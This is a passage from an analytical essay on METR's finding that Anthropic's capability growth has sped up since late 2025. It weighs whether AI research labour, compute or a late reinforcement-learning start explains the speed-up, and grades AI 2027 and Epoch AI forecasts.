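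The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result relies on models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that, with public models alone, one could still argue that scores jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the trend was otherwise unchanged.

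METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it was not confident in its final view.

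Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. An outsider would need the redacted material to estimate returns to experimental compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster.

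The result went against expectations. According to METR's report (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns diminish and progress has relied on growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, these forecasters underestimated either how much research labour AI would add or how much that labour would achieve without a matching rise in compute.

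### Could compute alone explain it?

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, capability growth is proportional to compute growth, so the growth of Anthropic's compute matters a great deal.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough measure of growth in compute spending. Its annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 was about 13 times its total for 2023, which is growth of a little under fourfold a year. Spending grew fourfold over the following year, so total spending stayed on trend for most of the period in which the rate of capability growth doubled. It then rose by almost 80% in the third quarter of 2026, too late to explain much of the acceleration that METR measured.

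Experimental compute could still have grown faster than total compute if Anthropic moved chips to experiments from other uses. Whitfill and colleagues' equations can be used to calculate how large that shift would have to be. Equal steps on AECI correspond to equal proportional steps in time horizon, so doubling the slope of AECI doubles the growth rate of time horizon in their model. The table assumes that training compute stayed on its old trend, that returns to research (λ/β) are 0.95, as they estimate, and that λ is 0.7.

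| Speed-up in capability growth | Speed-up needed in algorithmic progress | Experimental compute needed, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2-fold |
| 2 | 3.1 | 5-fold |
| 3 | 5.1 | 10-fold |

The last column gives only the initial jump. Ideas get harder to find, so sustaining a doubled pace would require experimental compute to grow about 70-fold a year instead of fourfold.

At OpenAI, experiments and related work recently took a little under half of all compute. If Anthropic divided its compute similarly, giving every chip to experiments would have only slightly more than doubled experimental compute. That would be just enough for the lowest speed-up METR considers plausible, and would have left nothing for customers or final training runs. If research did speed up by a factor of 2, compute can't be the only thing that determines its pace.

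This counts against the premise that experimental compute is the only research input, but not against Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of the return to training compute, which could be exactly right even if algorithms now improve three times as fast. If AI labour is the cause of the faster improvement, the delays they calculated from a compute slowdown are probably too long.

### How much research labour would it take?

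Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, makes a similar calculation for labour. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they must be improving two to three times as fast. Labour is only one input to algorithms. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four- to ninefold. Ideas have also been getting harder to find at a faster rate, so Cotra settles on roughly tenfold.

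This is close to the results of informal polls of Anthropic's staff, in which users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The match is only limited support for the assumed returns, because a different assumption would fit as well. If labour had a weight of only one-third, in line with the spending shares used earlier, the required speed-up would be 2 to 3 cubed, or 8- to 27-fold, a range that also includes 12. METR found the self-reports hard to interpret.

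Tadepalli, the GovAI researcher, thinks compute explains more of the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times the labour. If compute rises in proportion, doubling both is enough, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. He calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

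The argument shows how much the attribution depends on an input only Anthropic can see. But the argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and the spending figures barely support it before the third quarter of 2026, unless experiments took a rising share while sales to customers were also growing fast.

### Is it a late arrival?

Another possible explanation, which doesn't depend on AI speeding up research, is that Anthropic may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because they weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar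 one in late 2025. Although each company sped up once, the best score across the industry did not speed up twice.

On this view, the acceleration reflects high returns to using compute for reinforcement learning, which started from a low base. Those returns should shrink as reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the compute budget, whereas a speed-up from AI labour could keep growing. METR concedes part of this point, and includes Anthropic's unusually slow progress from 2023 to 2025 and AECI's emphasis on tasks that are easy to check among its reasons why it might be overestimating the acceleration.

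The two accounts predict different results for 2027. If Anthropic caught up once, its scores should keep rising along the new, steeper line. If AI labour is responsible and its contribution is growing, as METR believes, the line should bend further upwards. One year of data, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, isn't enough to tell which account is right. The late-arrival account fits the start of the acceleration well, but it doesn't address the evidence that persuaded METR that AI was the main cause by October 2026, because Anthropic has redacted that evidence.

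### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

All of these results use benchmarks. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* instead compares forecasts of time horizon with data on work that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave to AI. Naam now puts the 80% horizon at OpenAI at about 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The equivalent at Google was about nine minutes.

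Time horizons estimated from index scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

Much of the gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. *AI 2027* used METR's definition and warned that real work might differ considerably. Removing the full factor of ten leaves a three- to fourfold gap, or about two doublings. At one doubling every four months, performance on real tasks would be about eight months behind performance on the benchmark. Benchmark tasks are also tidier, because a program has to be able to grade the answers.

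A constant gap of this kind is a fault in the capability measure. Dividing every task length by the same factor doesn't change the elasticity, so a forecaster only has to change the predicted dates.

Naam's claim that the gap is widening is more serious. He reports that the horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If that continued, added compute would improve performance on real research less than it improved benchmark scores. Suppose the benchmark horizon rose tenfold in a year and the horizon on OpenAI's tasks rose twofold. For the same growth in compute, the elasticity for real tasks would be only 30% of the benchmark's.

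The four months from June to October are a short test of the benchmark trend, which predicts only about one doubling in that time at the faster recent pace. The tasks weren't fixed in advance either, so harder requests may have hidden some of the improvement. OpenAI could settle whether they did by running its older models on the October tasks. Until then, the internal data are good evidence that benchmark horizons shouldn't be read as the length of job one can delegate, but weak evidence about returns to compute.

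### Grading *AI 2027* and Epoch AI

*AI 2027* made dated predictions about compute, research speed and task length, which can be graded separately. Dean's forecast had the world's AI-relevant compute growing 2.25-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it actually grew 2.6-fold over a recent year, which would give about 16% more compute than forecast after one year. The forecast for growth in total supply was therefore nearly right, although the forecast for any one developer also depended on its share of that supply.

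The other two grades conflict. Mowshowitz judges that a twofold speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam finds task lengths far behind it. Neither separates errors in compute from errors in returns, but the supply of compute was close to the forecast, so it is unlikely to explain either result. The scenario seems to have been too optimistic about how long a task AI could finish alone, and somewhat too cautious about how much AI would speed up research before it could finish such tasks. Anthropic staff told METR that most of the gain comes from assistance and little from autonomous work, which fits both grades.

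The AI Futures Project's later model pushes back the date for full automation of coding, partly because the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI would help research in the meantime. If METR's central figure is right, they may have corrected that estimate in the wrong direction, at least for Anthropic.

Epoch AI's projection that longer lead times would slow investment has so far been wrong about compute, because spending has grown faster than expected. The projection covered only how much compute developers would buy, so its error is not evidence about what that compute achieves.
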